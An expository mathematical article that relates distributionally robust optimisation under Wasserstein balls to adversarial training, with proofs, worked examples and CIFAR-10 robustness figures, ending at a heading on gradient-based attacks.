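# Distributionally robust optimisation and adversarial training: replacing the worst-case distribution with perturbed data

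## Two objectives for robust training, and the distributions and maps they use

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model, or makes any other decision under uncertainty, to perform as well as possible under the worst probability distribution in some set. In machine learning, the set usually consists of all distributions close to that of the training data. Adversarial training is a related but more practical method that changes each training example slightly, in a direction that raises the model's error, and fits the model to the changed examples. Under some conditions the two methods solve the same problem, but in general adversarial training solves only part of the DRO problem.

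Each method is concerned with how badly an image classifier does when every image changes a little. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, trained a neural network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it classified 93.12% of the test images correctly. When AutoAttack, a standard suite of attack algorithms, searched for harmful changes of Euclidean length at most 0.5 to each image, accuracy fell to 0.20%. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers that encode an image, is about 0.009 per number on a scale from 0 to 1.

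We can also measure how well the network does when the whole distribution of images shifts a little. Its accuracy was 87.12% on CIFAR-10.1 and 83.14% on CIFAR-10.2, two other test sets with the same ten classes. These are only two particular shifts, and nobody chose the images to cause errors, so the results don't limit how far accuracy could fall under another shift. To define the worst small shift, we first need to say when two distributions are close.

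### Distributions, maps and couplings

A data point $z = (x, y)$ consists of an input $x$ and a label $y$, and the loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ is the error of a model with parameters $\theta$ on that point. A training set $z_1, \dots, z_n$ defines the empirical distribution $P_n$, which puts weight $1/n$ on each point. Ordinary training minimises the average loss $\mathbb{E}_{P_n}[\ell(\theta, Z)]$. Below, $P$ is the distribution around which we want robustness, in practice nearly always $P_n$.

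A perturbation map $T$ sends each data point to one perturbed point. The pushforward $T_\#P$ is the distribution of $T(Z)$ when $Z$ follows $P$. For a finite data set, as Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, explains, this amounts to moving the points and leaving their weights alone, so $T_\#P_n$ puts weight $1/n$ on each $T(z_i)$. The property that matters for training is a change of variables:

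$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim T_\#P}[\ell(\theta, Z)] = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P}[\ell(\theta, T(Z))].$$

The left side is the expected loss under a new distribution, and the right side is the average loss on perturbed data. Perturbing examples one by one and training on the results therefore means training on a different distribution.

Couplings, also called transport plans, generalise maps. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of a pair $(Z, Z')$ in which $Z$ follows $P$ and $Z'$ follows $Q$. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the two distributions to piles of sand and the coupling to instructions for reshaping one pile into the other. For each origin, the plan fixes what share of the sand goes to each destination. A map is the special case in which all the sand at an origin goes to the same destination.

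The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. Given a distance $d$ between data points,

$$W_p(P, Q) = \Big( \inf_{\gamma} \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[d(Z, Z')^p\big] \Big)^{1/p} \quad (1 \le p < \infty), \qquad W_\infty(P, Q) = \inf_{\gamma}\, \operatorname{ess\,sup}_\gamma\, d(Z, Z'),$$

where the infimum runs over all couplings and the essential supremum is the largest distance moved, ignoring events of probability zero. $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ grows, and it tends to $W_\infty$. Long moves weigh more and more heavily along the way. At $p = \infty$ only the longest move counts, and it makes no difference how much mass travels that far.

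A coupling can produce some distributions that a map cannot. Suppose the training inputs are two numbers, 0 and 10, with weight 1/2 each, and $Q$ puts weight 1/4 on 0, 1/4 on 2 and 1/2 on 10. The optimal transport plan moves half of the mass at 0 to 2 and leaves the rest in place. A map cannot do this because it must send all the mass at 0 to a single point, so the pushforward of the training distribution has either two points of weight 1/2 or one point of weight 1. The distances between the training distribution and $Q$ are $W_1 = \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 0.5$, $W_2 = \sqrt{\tfrac14 \cdot 4} = 1$ and $W_\infty = 2$.

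For classifiers the distance $d$ needs one more ingredient. If mass could move between labels, the cheapest way to raise the loss would often be to take a photograph of a cat and call it a truck, which tells us nothing about the model. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, rule this out by making the cost of changing a label infinite:

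$$d\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = \|x - x'\| \ \text{ if } y = y', \qquad \infty \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Only the inputs can then move. Making the cost infinite outside one region of an image similarly confines changes to that region. Because no mass can move between labels at finite cost, every distribution at finite distance from $P$ has the same class proportions as $P$. A distribution in which ships are twice as common is therefore infinitely far from $P$, even if the shift looks harmless.

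### Three objectives

With these definitions, the question about a shifting distribution becomes a formula. The DRO risk is the largest expected loss over all distributions within Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$:

$$\sup_{Q:\; W_p(Q, P) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)].$$

Other measures of closeness suit this purpose less well. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for instance, any distribution that puts mass outside the training set is infinitely far from $P_n$, so the worst case can only reweight the training examples. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions on new points, which are reached by moving the data. The choice of $d$ determines which shifts count as small. If $d$ measures pixel differences and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the ball around CIFAR-10 almost certainly excludes CIFAR-10.1, because the new photographs differ from the old ones by far more than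 0.5.

The penalised risk drops the fixed radius and subtracts a charge for distance instead:

$$\sup_{Q} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)] - \lambda\, W_2^2(Q, P) \Big\}, \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps $Q$ close to the data, and a small one lets it move farther away. Peyré notes that a suitable choice of $\lambda$ links this problem to the one with a radius, but that the two differ for an arbitrary fixed $\lambda$. The radius that corresponds to a given $\lambda$ depends on the model, so it can change during training. Even so, it follows directly from the definition that the expected loss under every $Q$ within $W_2$ distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$ is at most the penalised risk plus $\lambda\varepsilon^2$.

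The pointwise adversarial risk answers the question about individual images. It takes the largest loss within distance $\varepsilon$ of each data point and averages the results:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P}\Big[ \sup_{z:\; d(z, Z) \le \varepsilon} \ell(\theta, z) \Big].$$

This is the target of standard adversarial training. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that the pointwise adversarial risk equals the DRO risk for $W_\infty$. Standard adversarial training therefore protects against the distributions reachable without moving any mass further than $\varepsilon$, but not against a shift that moves some of the data a long way and the rest hardly at all. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that it accounts for local perturbations but does not protect against global distribution shifts, which seems to us too strong as a general statement.

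DRO is much older than adversarial training. Kuhn and colleagues trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Wasserstein balls came later, in Pflug and Wozabal's 2007 work on investment portfolios. Adversarial training developed separately, after Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the fast gradient sign method, which perturbs each example by maximising a linear approximation of the loss, and others extended it by taking several such steps per example. Madry and colleagues then observed that all these procedures are attempts to solve the same min-max problem, which is to minimise the pointwise adversarial risk over $\theta$. In 2017 Sinha and colleagues interpreted adversarial training as DRO. They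 described the objective of Madry and colleagues as a constrained version of the penalised problem, and built a training procedure with guarantees on the penalised form. Pydi and Jog's theorem followed two years later. Most recently, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues have treated the perturbation map itself as the unknown in the penalised problem.

### The ordering, and three gaps

Comparing the objectives takes one more quantity, which sits between the DRO risk and the pointwise adversarial risk. Suppose the worst case may use only maps, but the budget applies to the average move and not to each move separately. The best value of a map under an average budget is

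$$\sup_{T:\; \mathbb{E}_P[d(Z, T(Z))^p] \le \varepsilon^p} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, T(Z))].$$

An actual algorithm finds some particular map $\hat T$ that respects the limit $\varepsilon$ at every point. The expected loss under its pushforward, $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta, \hat T(Z))]$, is the attained risk, and it is the number that a training run really works with. For any $p \ge 1$ the four quantities line up:

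$$\text{DRO risk} \;\ge\; \text{best map, average budget} \;\ge\; \text{pointwise adversarial risk} \;\ge\; \text{attained risk}.$$

A map is one kind of coupling, so if its average cost is within budget, its pushforward lies in the Wasserstein ball. If no point moves further than $\varepsilon$, the average of $d^p$ cannot exceed $\varepsilon^p$. The value an algorithm finds cannot exceed the maximum it is searching for. Pydi and Jog proved the inequality between the DRO risk and the pointwise adversarial risk for a budget that applies to each label's inputs separately. Pooling the budget across labels only enlarges the set of distributions, so the inequality still holds.

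Each step down the chain loses something different:

- The **splitting gap** is the DRO risk minus the best value of a map under the same average budget. It arises because a map cannot divide the mass of one data point.
- The **budget gap** is the best value of a map under an average budget $\varepsilon$ minus the best value when every point has the limit $\varepsilon$. It arises because points cannot lend each other unused budget.
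- The **search gap** is the best value of an allowed map minus the value of the map that the algorithm found.

Together they add up to the whole difference between the DRO risk and the attained risk.

Two training points, 0 and 10, are enough to produce all three. Suppose they have the same label, and the model is wrong (loss 1) on inputs from 2 to 8 inclusive and right (loss 0) elsewhere. Each point then has to move a distance of 2 to be misclassified. With $p = 2$, moving a share $m$ of the total mass that far uses $4m$ of the budget $\varepsilon^2$.

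| Radius $\varepsilon$ | DRO risk | Best map, average budget | Pointwise adversarial risk | Attained by gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 9/16 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At radius 1 the budget allows a quarter of the mass to move, which is half the mass of one data point. A coupling can split a point this way but a map cannot, so the entire difference is a splitting gap. At radius 1.5 a map can move one whole point if the other stays still. A limit of 1.5 on each point rules out even that move, so the budget gap is 1/2. At radius 2 every method could in principle make the model wrong everywhere. But the loss is flat around both data points, so its gradient there is zero, an algorithm that follows the gradient never leaves the start, and the search gap is 1. Real training uses smoother losses, whose gradients are rarely this uninformative, so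 the last column exaggerates the effect.

The same example shows how a penalty differs from a radius. Each unit of mass moved into the region of errors gains 1 and incurs a penalty of $4\lambda$, so the best choice is to move nothing if $\lambda$ is above 1/4 and everything if it is below. The solution for radius 1.5, which moves 9/16 of the mass, is optimal only at $\lambda = 1/4$, where every other amount is equally good.

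Search gaps also occur outside toy problems. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked their standard classifier with both AutoAttack and projected gradient descent, a simpler attack that takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. At the same radius, accuracy fell to 0.20% under AutoAttack but only to 14.76% under projected gradient descent. If we count errors as the loss, projected gradient descent attained a risk of 85.24% when the true pointwise adversarial risk was at least 99.80%, so its search gap was between 14.56 and 14.76 percentage points. They also define a corresponding quantity for the penalised problem, the "adversarial error" of a map, which is the penalised risk minus the value that the map achieves.

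### A linear problem with too many unknowns

On paper, the DRO problem looks like the easiest in this ordering to solve. For a fixed model, the expected loss is linear in the distribution. For example, the expected loss under an equal mixture of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ is the average of the expected losses under each. The Wasserstein ball is convex, so mixtures of distributions in the ball stay in the ball. The problem is therefore to maximise a linear function over a convex set, where every local maximum is a global maximum.

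Searching for the worst-case distribution is difficult because a distribution assigns a weight to every possible input, so the search has infinitely many variables. Kuhn and colleagues call this search "nature's subproblem" and regard it as the feature that distinguishes DRO from other kinds of optimisation under uncertainty. Rounding the inputs makes the number of variables finite but does not help much. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take 256 values, there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images, and each needs a weight. Even checking whether a candidate distribution lies in the ball can be intractable. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that computing $W_2$ between a continuous distribution and one with only two locations is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of difficult combinatorial problems.

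Searching over maps keeps the problem to a manageable size, but the problem is no longer linear. For a finite data set, a map is a list of $n$ new positions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that list contains about 154 million numbers, and when the limit applies pointwise, each image is a separate problem. But a neural network's loss is neither linear nor concave in its input, so the search for each new position can end at a local maximum that is not the global one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this point about many modern model classes, and Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations (units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged).

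Whether a search over maps also gives up some of the DRO risk depends on the data. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) considers the case in which $P$ has a density. Brenier's theorem, a result on transport with squared Euclidean cost, then gives an optimal map from $P$ to every candidate $Q$ with finite variance, so the splitting gap is zero for $p = 2$. A training set has no density because it consists of $n$ separate point masses, and the budget may allow moving only part of the mass at one point, which a map cannot do.

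## When perturbing each data point gives the exact worst-case distribution

A map sends all the mass at a data point to one place, so it falls short of the worst case whenever reaching it requires dividing that mass. In two versions of the DRO problem, dividing the mass never increases the worst-case value, for any data distribution. One version limits the longest move, as in a $W_\infty$ ball, and the other penalises squared distance instead of imposing a limit. If the limit is on the average move, dividing can increase the worst-case value, but maps can still reproduce the result if the data have a density. The model is fixed below, so we write $\ell(z)$ for $\ell(\theta, z)$.

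### A limit on the longest move

Write $\ell_\varepsilon(z)$ for the largest loss within distance $\varepsilon$ of $z$. The pointwise adversarial risk is then $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\varepsilon(Z)]$, and the claim is that

$$\sup_{Q:\; W_\infty(Q,P) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\varepsilon(Z)].$$

The first half of the proof shows that no distribution in the ball has an expected loss above the pointwise adversarial risk. For any $Q$ in the ball, some coupling turns $P$ into $Q$ without moving any mass further than $\varepsilon$. Under this coupling the destination $Z'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the origin $Z$, so $\ell(Z') \le \ell_\varepsilon(Z)$. Averaging both sides gives $\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\varepsilon(Z)]$. The existence of the coupling needs care because $W_\infty$ is an infimum, so its definition supplies only couplings whose longest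 move is below $\varepsilon + 1/n$, one for each $n$. Pydi and Jog showed that some of these couplings converge to one whose longest move is at most $\varepsilon$.

For the second half, let $T(z)$ be a point with the largest loss within $\varepsilon$ of $z$. Pairing each $z$ with $T(z)$ gives a coupling that moves no point further than $\varepsilon$, so $T_\#P$ lies in the ball. By change of variables, its expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(T(Z))] = \mathbb{E}_P[\ell_\varepsilon(Z)]$. This equals the upper bound, so $T_\#P$ is a worst-case distribution.

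Splitting a point's mass can't increase the worst-case loss here, because every part has the same limit on how far it can move. If half of the mass at $z$ can move to a high-loss input, the other half can move there too without reducing how far other points can move.

The second half of the proof assumed that a point with the largest loss exists, but it may not. For example, let $\ell(z) = z$ for $0 \le z < 1$ and $\ell(z) = 0$ elsewhere, with a data point at 0 and $\varepsilon = 1$. The losses within reach come arbitrarily close to 1, but none equals 1. Kuhn and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the set of possible data points is compact (closed and bounded, in a Euclidean space) and that the loss is upper semicontinuous, which means that its value at a jump is never below the values it approaches there. Image classifiers usually satisfy both conditions, because pixel values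 lie between 0 and 1 and the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers train on is continuous in the input. The error rate jumps at the boundary between two classes, but it is upper semicontinuous as long as a tie counts as an error.

The function $T$ must also be measurable, so that events such as "$T(Z)$ lies in this region" have a probability. This is not a problem for a finite training set, where $T$ is just a list of $n$ points. With a continuum of inputs, many may have several equally bad neighbours, and choosing arbitrarily among them for every input could make $T$ non-measurable. Kuhn and colleagues avoid this with a selection theorem from Rockafellar and Wets's textbook *Variational Analysis*. Under their two conditions, the set of worst neighbours varies measurably with $z$, and the theorem then guarantees a measurable way to pick one member from each set.

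Pydi and Jog pointed out that even $\ell_\varepsilon$ can fail to be measurable, so they instead defined the adversarial risk using Markov kernels. A kernel assigns to each input and label a probability distribution over perturbed inputs, so it allows random perturbations. Their theorem requires neither compactness nor continuity of the loss, but it does not show that a single deterministic map is enough. Kuhn and colleagues prove this under slightly stronger conditions, which seem to us harmless for images. They trace the equivalence to work on discrete data by Gao and colleagues in 2017, two years before Pydi and Jog's paper.

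Their own proof of the upper bound uses duality. Suppose that moves of up to $\varepsilon$ carry no penalty and that any longer move carries a penalty of 1 per unit of mass. The $W_\infty$ ball is then the set of distributions reachable with zero total penalty. With a multiplier $\lambda$ on the penalty, the worst case at each point is the larger of two values: $\ell_\varepsilon$, the largest loss within $\varepsilon$, and the largest loss further away minus $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the second value falls below the first, and only $\ell_\varepsilon$ remains. Penalising movement also gives the other exact results.

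### A price on distance

The penalised risk has a price from the start. For this problem three steps lead from a search over distributions to a search over maps:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sup_Q \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] - \lambda W_2^2(Q,P) \big\}
&= \sup_{\gamma:\; Z \sim P} \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\ell(Z') - \lambda\, d(Z,Z')^2\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_P\Big[ \sup_{z'} \big\{ \ell(z') - \lambda\, d(z',Z)^2 \big\} \Big] \\
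&= \sup_T\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[ \ell(T(Z)) - \lambda\, d(T(Z),Z)^2 \big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first step replaces $W_2^2$ by its definition, the smallest average cost over couplings of $P$ and $Q$. Subtracting this minimum is the same as choosing the coupling that makes the difference largest. Choosing $Q$ and then a coupling of $P$ with $Q$ amounts to choosing any coupling whose origins follow $P$, so $Q$ is no longer a separate variable.

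The second step is to maximise at each origin separately. A coupling specifies where the mass at each origin goes, possibly to several destinations. Its contribution at an origin is the average of $\ell(z') - \lambda d(z',Z)^2$ over the destinations, which cannot exceed the largest value among them. Sending all the mass to a best destination achieves that value. The result is the dual form of the penalised risk, on which Sinha and colleagues based their training procedure.

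In the third step, the maximum moves outside the expectation. Any map gives at most the best value at each point, so the last line cannot exceed the one above it. A measurable map that sends every point to a best destination attains this bound. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that such a map exists when the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance moved. Moving a point by $r$ then gains at most $Lr$ and incurs a penalty of $\lambda r^2$. The net gain is at most $L^2/(4\lambda)$ and is negative once $r$ exceeds $L/\lambda$, so a best destination exists within distance $L/\lambda$ of each point. Measurability follows from the same selection theorem as before.

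The last line penalises a map for the moves it makes, while the penalised risk uses the smallest penalty for producing the same distribution. A map's penalty may be much larger than necessary, but at the optimum the two penalties are equal. If a plan from $P$ to $T_\#P$ had a smaller penalty than the optimal map $T$, the objective in the first line would exceed its maximum. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues accordingly show that an optimal map gives both a worst-case distribution and an optimal coupling between that distribution and the data.

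Nothing in this derivation requires a density. For a training set, the map form reads

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \max_{z_i'} \big\{ \ell(z_i') - \lambda\, d(z_i', z_i)^2 \big\},$$

which is $n$ separate problems with one new position in each. In the example with data points at 0 and 10, dividing a point's mass was optimal only at $\lambda = 1/4$, where moving any amount was equally good. With a price, dividing mass is only ever a way of breaking ties.

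### A quadratic loss, worked in full

Let the data be real numbers, let $d(z,z') = |z - z'|$, and take $\ell(z) = z^2/2$ with $\lambda = 1$. The best destination for a data point $z$ maximises

$$\frac{z'^2}{2} - (z' - z)^2.$$

The derivative with respect to $z'$ is $z' - 2(z' - z)$, which is zero at $z' = 2z$. The second derivative is $-1$, so this is the unique maximum. The optimal map is $T(z) = 2z$, and the value at $z$ is

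$$\frac{(2z)^2}{2} - (2z - z)^2 = 2z^2 - z^2 = z^2,$$

against an unperturbed loss of $z^2/2$. Doubling every data point quadruples the loss to $2z^2$, and the penalty takes half of that away again. Repeated gradient steps converge to the same destination if they are small enough.

For a training set with the two points 1 and 3, the pushforward puts weight 1/2 on each of 2 and 6. Its expected loss is $(2 + 18)/2 = 10$ and its squared $W_2$ distance from the data is $(1 + 9)/2 = 5$. The penalised risk is therefore 5, compared with an ordinary risk of 2.5. By the dual form, no other distribution has a penalised risk above 5, even if it splits the mass of either training point.

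Repeating the calculation for a general $\lambda > 1/2$ gives

$$T(z) = \frac{2\lambda}{2\lambda - 1}\, z, \qquad \max_{z'} \Big\{ \frac{z'^2}{2} - \lambda (z' - z)^2 \Big\} = \frac{\lambda}{2\lambda - 1}\, z^2.$$

A large $\lambda$ leaves the data almost unchanged, and both expressions grow without limit as $\lambda$ falls towards 1/2. Below 1/2, the penalised risk is infinite for any data, even if every data point is at 0. This is because the expanded objective contains the term $(\tfrac12 - \lambda) z'^2$, whose coefficient is now positive, so the value grows without limit as a point moves further away. At $\lambda = 1/2$, the $z'^2$ terms cancel and leave $zz' - z^2/2$, which is unbounded unless $z = 0$.

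This loss falls outside the theorem of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, because a quadratic function is not Lipschitz on the whole line. A Lipschitz loss grows at most linearly, so a quadratic penalty eventually overtakes it at any $\lambda > 0$. A quadratic loss can outgrow the penalty if $\lambda$ is too small, which is why there is a threshold at 1/2. On a bounded set of inputs, the quadratic loss is Lipschitz and cannot outgrow the penalty without limit, although for small $\lambda$ the best destination may lie at the edge of the set.

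### Data with a density

A limit on the average move is harder for maps, because the budget can run out partway through moving a data point. Brenier's theorem shows when maps can nevertheless reach every distribution that couplings can reach. Suppose that $P$ has a density on $\mathbb{R}^d$ and that both $P$ and $Q$ have finite second moments. Then there is a map $T$ such that

$$T_\#P = Q \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_P\big[\|T(Z) - Z\|^2\big] = W_2^2(P,Q).$$

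The map is unique up to a set of probability zero, and it is the gradient of a convex function. On the real line, it therefore never reverses the order of two points, and it sends each quantile of $P$, such as the median, to the same quantile of $Q$.

A density helps because no single point then carries any mass, and neighbouring points can go to different places. If $P$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $Q$ puts weight 1/2 on each of 0 and 1, the optimal map sends the left half of the interval to 0 and the right half to 1. If we spread the mass at each point in the two-point example evenly over a very short interval around it, a map at radius 1 can send the right half of the interval around 0 to 2 and leave the rest in place. The average squared move is just under 1, and the expected loss is 1/4, whereas no map of the original two points could achieve any loss at this radius.

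Every distribution in the $W_2$ ball is therefore the pushforward of $P$ under some map whose average squared move is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so the splitting gap is zero for such data. If a worst-case distribution exists, the Brenier map from $P$ to it is an optimal perturbation map. If none exists, some distributions in the ball still have expected loss arbitrarily close to the DRO risk, and perturbing the data with the maps to these distributions gives the same expected loss. With labelled data, the input distribution of each class must have a density, because mass cannot move between labels.

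Two papers have built methods on this theorem. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses it to replace the search for a penalised worst-case distribution with a search for a map. It proves that the pushforward of $P$ under an optimal map is an optimal distribution, and that the Brenier map from $P$ to an optimal distribution is an optimal map. This holds because a map's mean squared displacement is at least $W_2^2(T_\#P, P)$, so no map can achieve a better objective value than the best distribution, and by Brenier's theorem some map achieves the same value. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) starts from this result and formulates a min-max problem over the model parameters and the map.

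For the penalised risk, however, the density is not really necessary, because the derivation in the previous case reached the same map problem one point at a time, for any $P$. Cheng and colleagues note that the pointwise dual holds more generally, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues explicitly allow discrete data, unlike earlier work that relied on Brenier's theorem. This matters in practice because training uses a finite sample even when the theory assumes a density. Cheng and colleagues, for example, state their theory for the population but replace the expectation with a sample average in computation.

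Brenier's theorem is needed when the objective is not an average over individual points. The result of Xu and colleagues covers any finite-valued function of the distribution, while the pointwise argument covers only expected losses. Suppose that all the data lie at 0, and that the aim is to maximise the variance of $Z$ with a penalty of $\lambda = 1/2$. Moving half the mass to $1$ and half to $-1$ gives a variance of 1 and incurs a penalty of 1/2. A map must send all the mass to the same point, so the variance stays at zero. Splitting the mass improves the objective here, despite the penalty on distance, because the value of one destination depends on where the rest of the mass goes. The theorem is also needed for the original DRO problem, which has a fixed radius.

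### From a price back to a radius

A second duality result connects the fixed radius to the penalised risk. For the $W_2$ ball it reads

$$\sup_{Q:\; W_2(Q,P) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda \varepsilon^2 + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[ \sup_{z'} \big\{ \ell(z') - \lambda\, d(z',Z)^2 \big\} \Big] \Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, and the problem determines its value. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) proves the corresponding formula for $W_1$ balls around a finite data set, when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) states it for any reference distribution and very general transport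 costs. This version requires a positive radius, a lower semicontinuous cost (the mirror image of upper semicontinuous), and an upper semicontinuous loss with a finite expectation under $P$. The cost may be infinite, which covers the rule against changing labels, and the inner search then runs only over points reachable at finite cost.

The left side is at most the right side by the bound already drawn from the definition of the penalised risk. For the other direction, let $V(b)$ be the DRO risk as a function of the budget $b = \varepsilon^2$, and suppose it is finite. Mixing two transport plans averages both their costs and their expected losses, so $V$ is concave. At any positive budget $b$, there is therefore a line that touches $V$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Let $\lambda$ be its slope. Then $V(b') - \lambda b' \le V(b) - \lambda b$ for every budget $b'$. The largest value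 of $V(b') - \lambda b'$ over all $b'$ is the penalised risk, so the penalised risk plus $\lambda b$ is at most $V(b)$, which completes the proof.

The mixing step uses couplings. The same argument fails for maps on finite data because a mixture of two maps generally sends a point to two destinations, which a single map cannot do.

The formula reduces a search over distributions to the choice of one number, $\lambda$. As Shafiee and colleagues point out, the function on the right is convex in $\lambda$. The difficult part is now the inner maximum. The proof also shows that the multiplier is the slope of the DRO risk, which is how much the worst-case loss rises per unit increase in the squared radius.

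In the quadratic example everything is explicit. Write $m$ for $\mathbb{E}_P[Z^2]$ and assume that it is positive. The right side is the minimum of $\lambda\varepsilon^2 + \lambda m/(2\lambda - 1)$ over $\lambda > 1/2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac12\Big(1 + \frac{\sqrt m}{\varepsilon}\Big), \qquad \text{DRO risk} = \frac{(\sqrt m + \varepsilon)^2}{2}, \qquad T(z) = \Big(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt m}\Big) z.$$

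The map uses the whole average budget and reaches the DRO risk for any data distribution, even one without a density. So a density is sufficient for a map to be optimal under an average budget, but it isn't necessary for some losses.

Xu and colleagues relate the two problems through their first-order conditions. For a smooth loss, each point in a penalised worst case satisfies

$$T(z) - z = \frac{1}{2\lambda} \nabla \ell(T(z)).$$

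The point moves along the gradient of the loss at its destination, by an amount that shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. The worst-case distribution in a ball satisfies the same equation, with the multiplier replacing the chosen penalty, when the radius is binding and the gradient is not zero throughout that distribution. Xu and colleagues prove this for worst-case distributions that have a density. A penalty and a radius therefore correspond when the penalty equals the multiplier.

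A penalty $\lambda$ fixed in advance need not equal the multiplier for a given radius $\varepsilon$. In the formula above, that multiplier depends on $m$, so the same $\lambda$ corresponds to different radii on different data sets. The radius can also depend strongly on the model. Suppose the loss is $\theta z^2/2$, where training could change the curvature $\theta > 0$, and keep $\lambda = 1$. The worst-case distribution then lies at a distance of $\theta\sqrt m/(2 - \theta)$ from the data. This is $\sqrt m/3$ at $\theta = 0.5$, $\sqrt m$ at $\theta = 1$ and $3\sqrt m$ at $\theta = 1.5$, so tripling $\theta$ from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies the radius by nine. For $\theta \geq 2$, the penalised risk is infinite.

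Sometimes no penalty uniquely determines the desired radius. With the two points at 0 and 10, the DRO risk is $\varepsilon^2/4$ for every $\varepsilon$ up to 2, so all radii strictly between 0 and 2 share the multiplier 1/4. Training at radius 1 would then require setting $\lambda$ to exactly 1/4 and choosing the right solution among many tied ones.

### When no distribution reaches the worst case

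The DRO risk is a supremum, and there may be no distribution in the ball that attains it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give a small example with a single data point at 0, the loss $\ell(z) = \max(0, z - 1)$ and a $W_1$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. Take a share $1/k$ of the mass and move it to the point $\varepsilon k$. The cost is $\tfrac1k \cdot \varepsilon k = \varepsilon$, which is exactly the budget. Once $\varepsilon k$ exceeds 1, the expected loss is

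$$\frac1k (\varepsilon k - 1) = \varepsilon - \frac1k.$$

As $k$ grows, the share of the mass that moves shrinks, the distance it moves grows, and the expected loss approaches $\varepsilon$. No distribution in the ball attains $\varepsilon$. The loss is strictly less than $|z|$ for every $z$ other than 0, so if any mass moves, the expected loss is strictly less than the average distance from 0, which is at most $\varepsilon$. If no mass moves, the expected loss is zero.

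Kuhn and colleagues find the same pattern for $W_1$ balls whenever the loss is convex and Lipschitz on the whole space. The DRO risk is then the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the smallest Lipschitz constant of the loss, and usually no distribution attains it. Under $W_2$, such long moves are not worthwhile when the loss is Lipschitz, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. They can still be worthwhile when the loss grows quadratically. For example, replacing the loss above with $\max(0, z^2 - 1)$ gives a $W_2$ problem with no worst-case distribution.

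The example also shows that replacing a ball with a penalty can give the correct bound but a useless perturbation, even with the right multiplier. For a $W_1$ ball the penalty is $\lambda|z' - z|$, and the dual problem has its minimum at $\lambda = 1$, where its value is the correct DRO risk, $\varepsilon$. With this multiplier, the best destination for the data point, which maximises $\max(0, z' - 1) - |z'|$, is 0 itself. The optimal map therefore leaves the data unchanged, and its pushforward has an expected loss of zero.

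Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, within their class of losses, a worst-case distribution exists if the set of possible inputs is compact or the loss is concave. The first condition is natural for images because pixel values are limited. In the example, suppose inputs cannot exceed 10 in absolute value and $\varepsilon$ is below 10. The best plan then moves a share $\varepsilon/10$ of the mass to the point 10, for an expected loss of $0.9\varepsilon$. This worst case still splits the mass of the only data point. A map must move all of that mass together, by at most $\varepsilon$, so the most it can reach is $\max(0, \varepsilon - 1)$.

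## How multi-step gradient attacks compute a perturbation map

For a neural network, the best destination of a data point has no closed form like $T(z) = 2z$. Adversarial training approximates it by taking a few gradient steps from each data point. These steps define a perturbation map, though usually not an optimal one. The model and labels stay fixed below, so $\nabla \ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and $x$ or $z$ stands for the input alone.

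### One sign step

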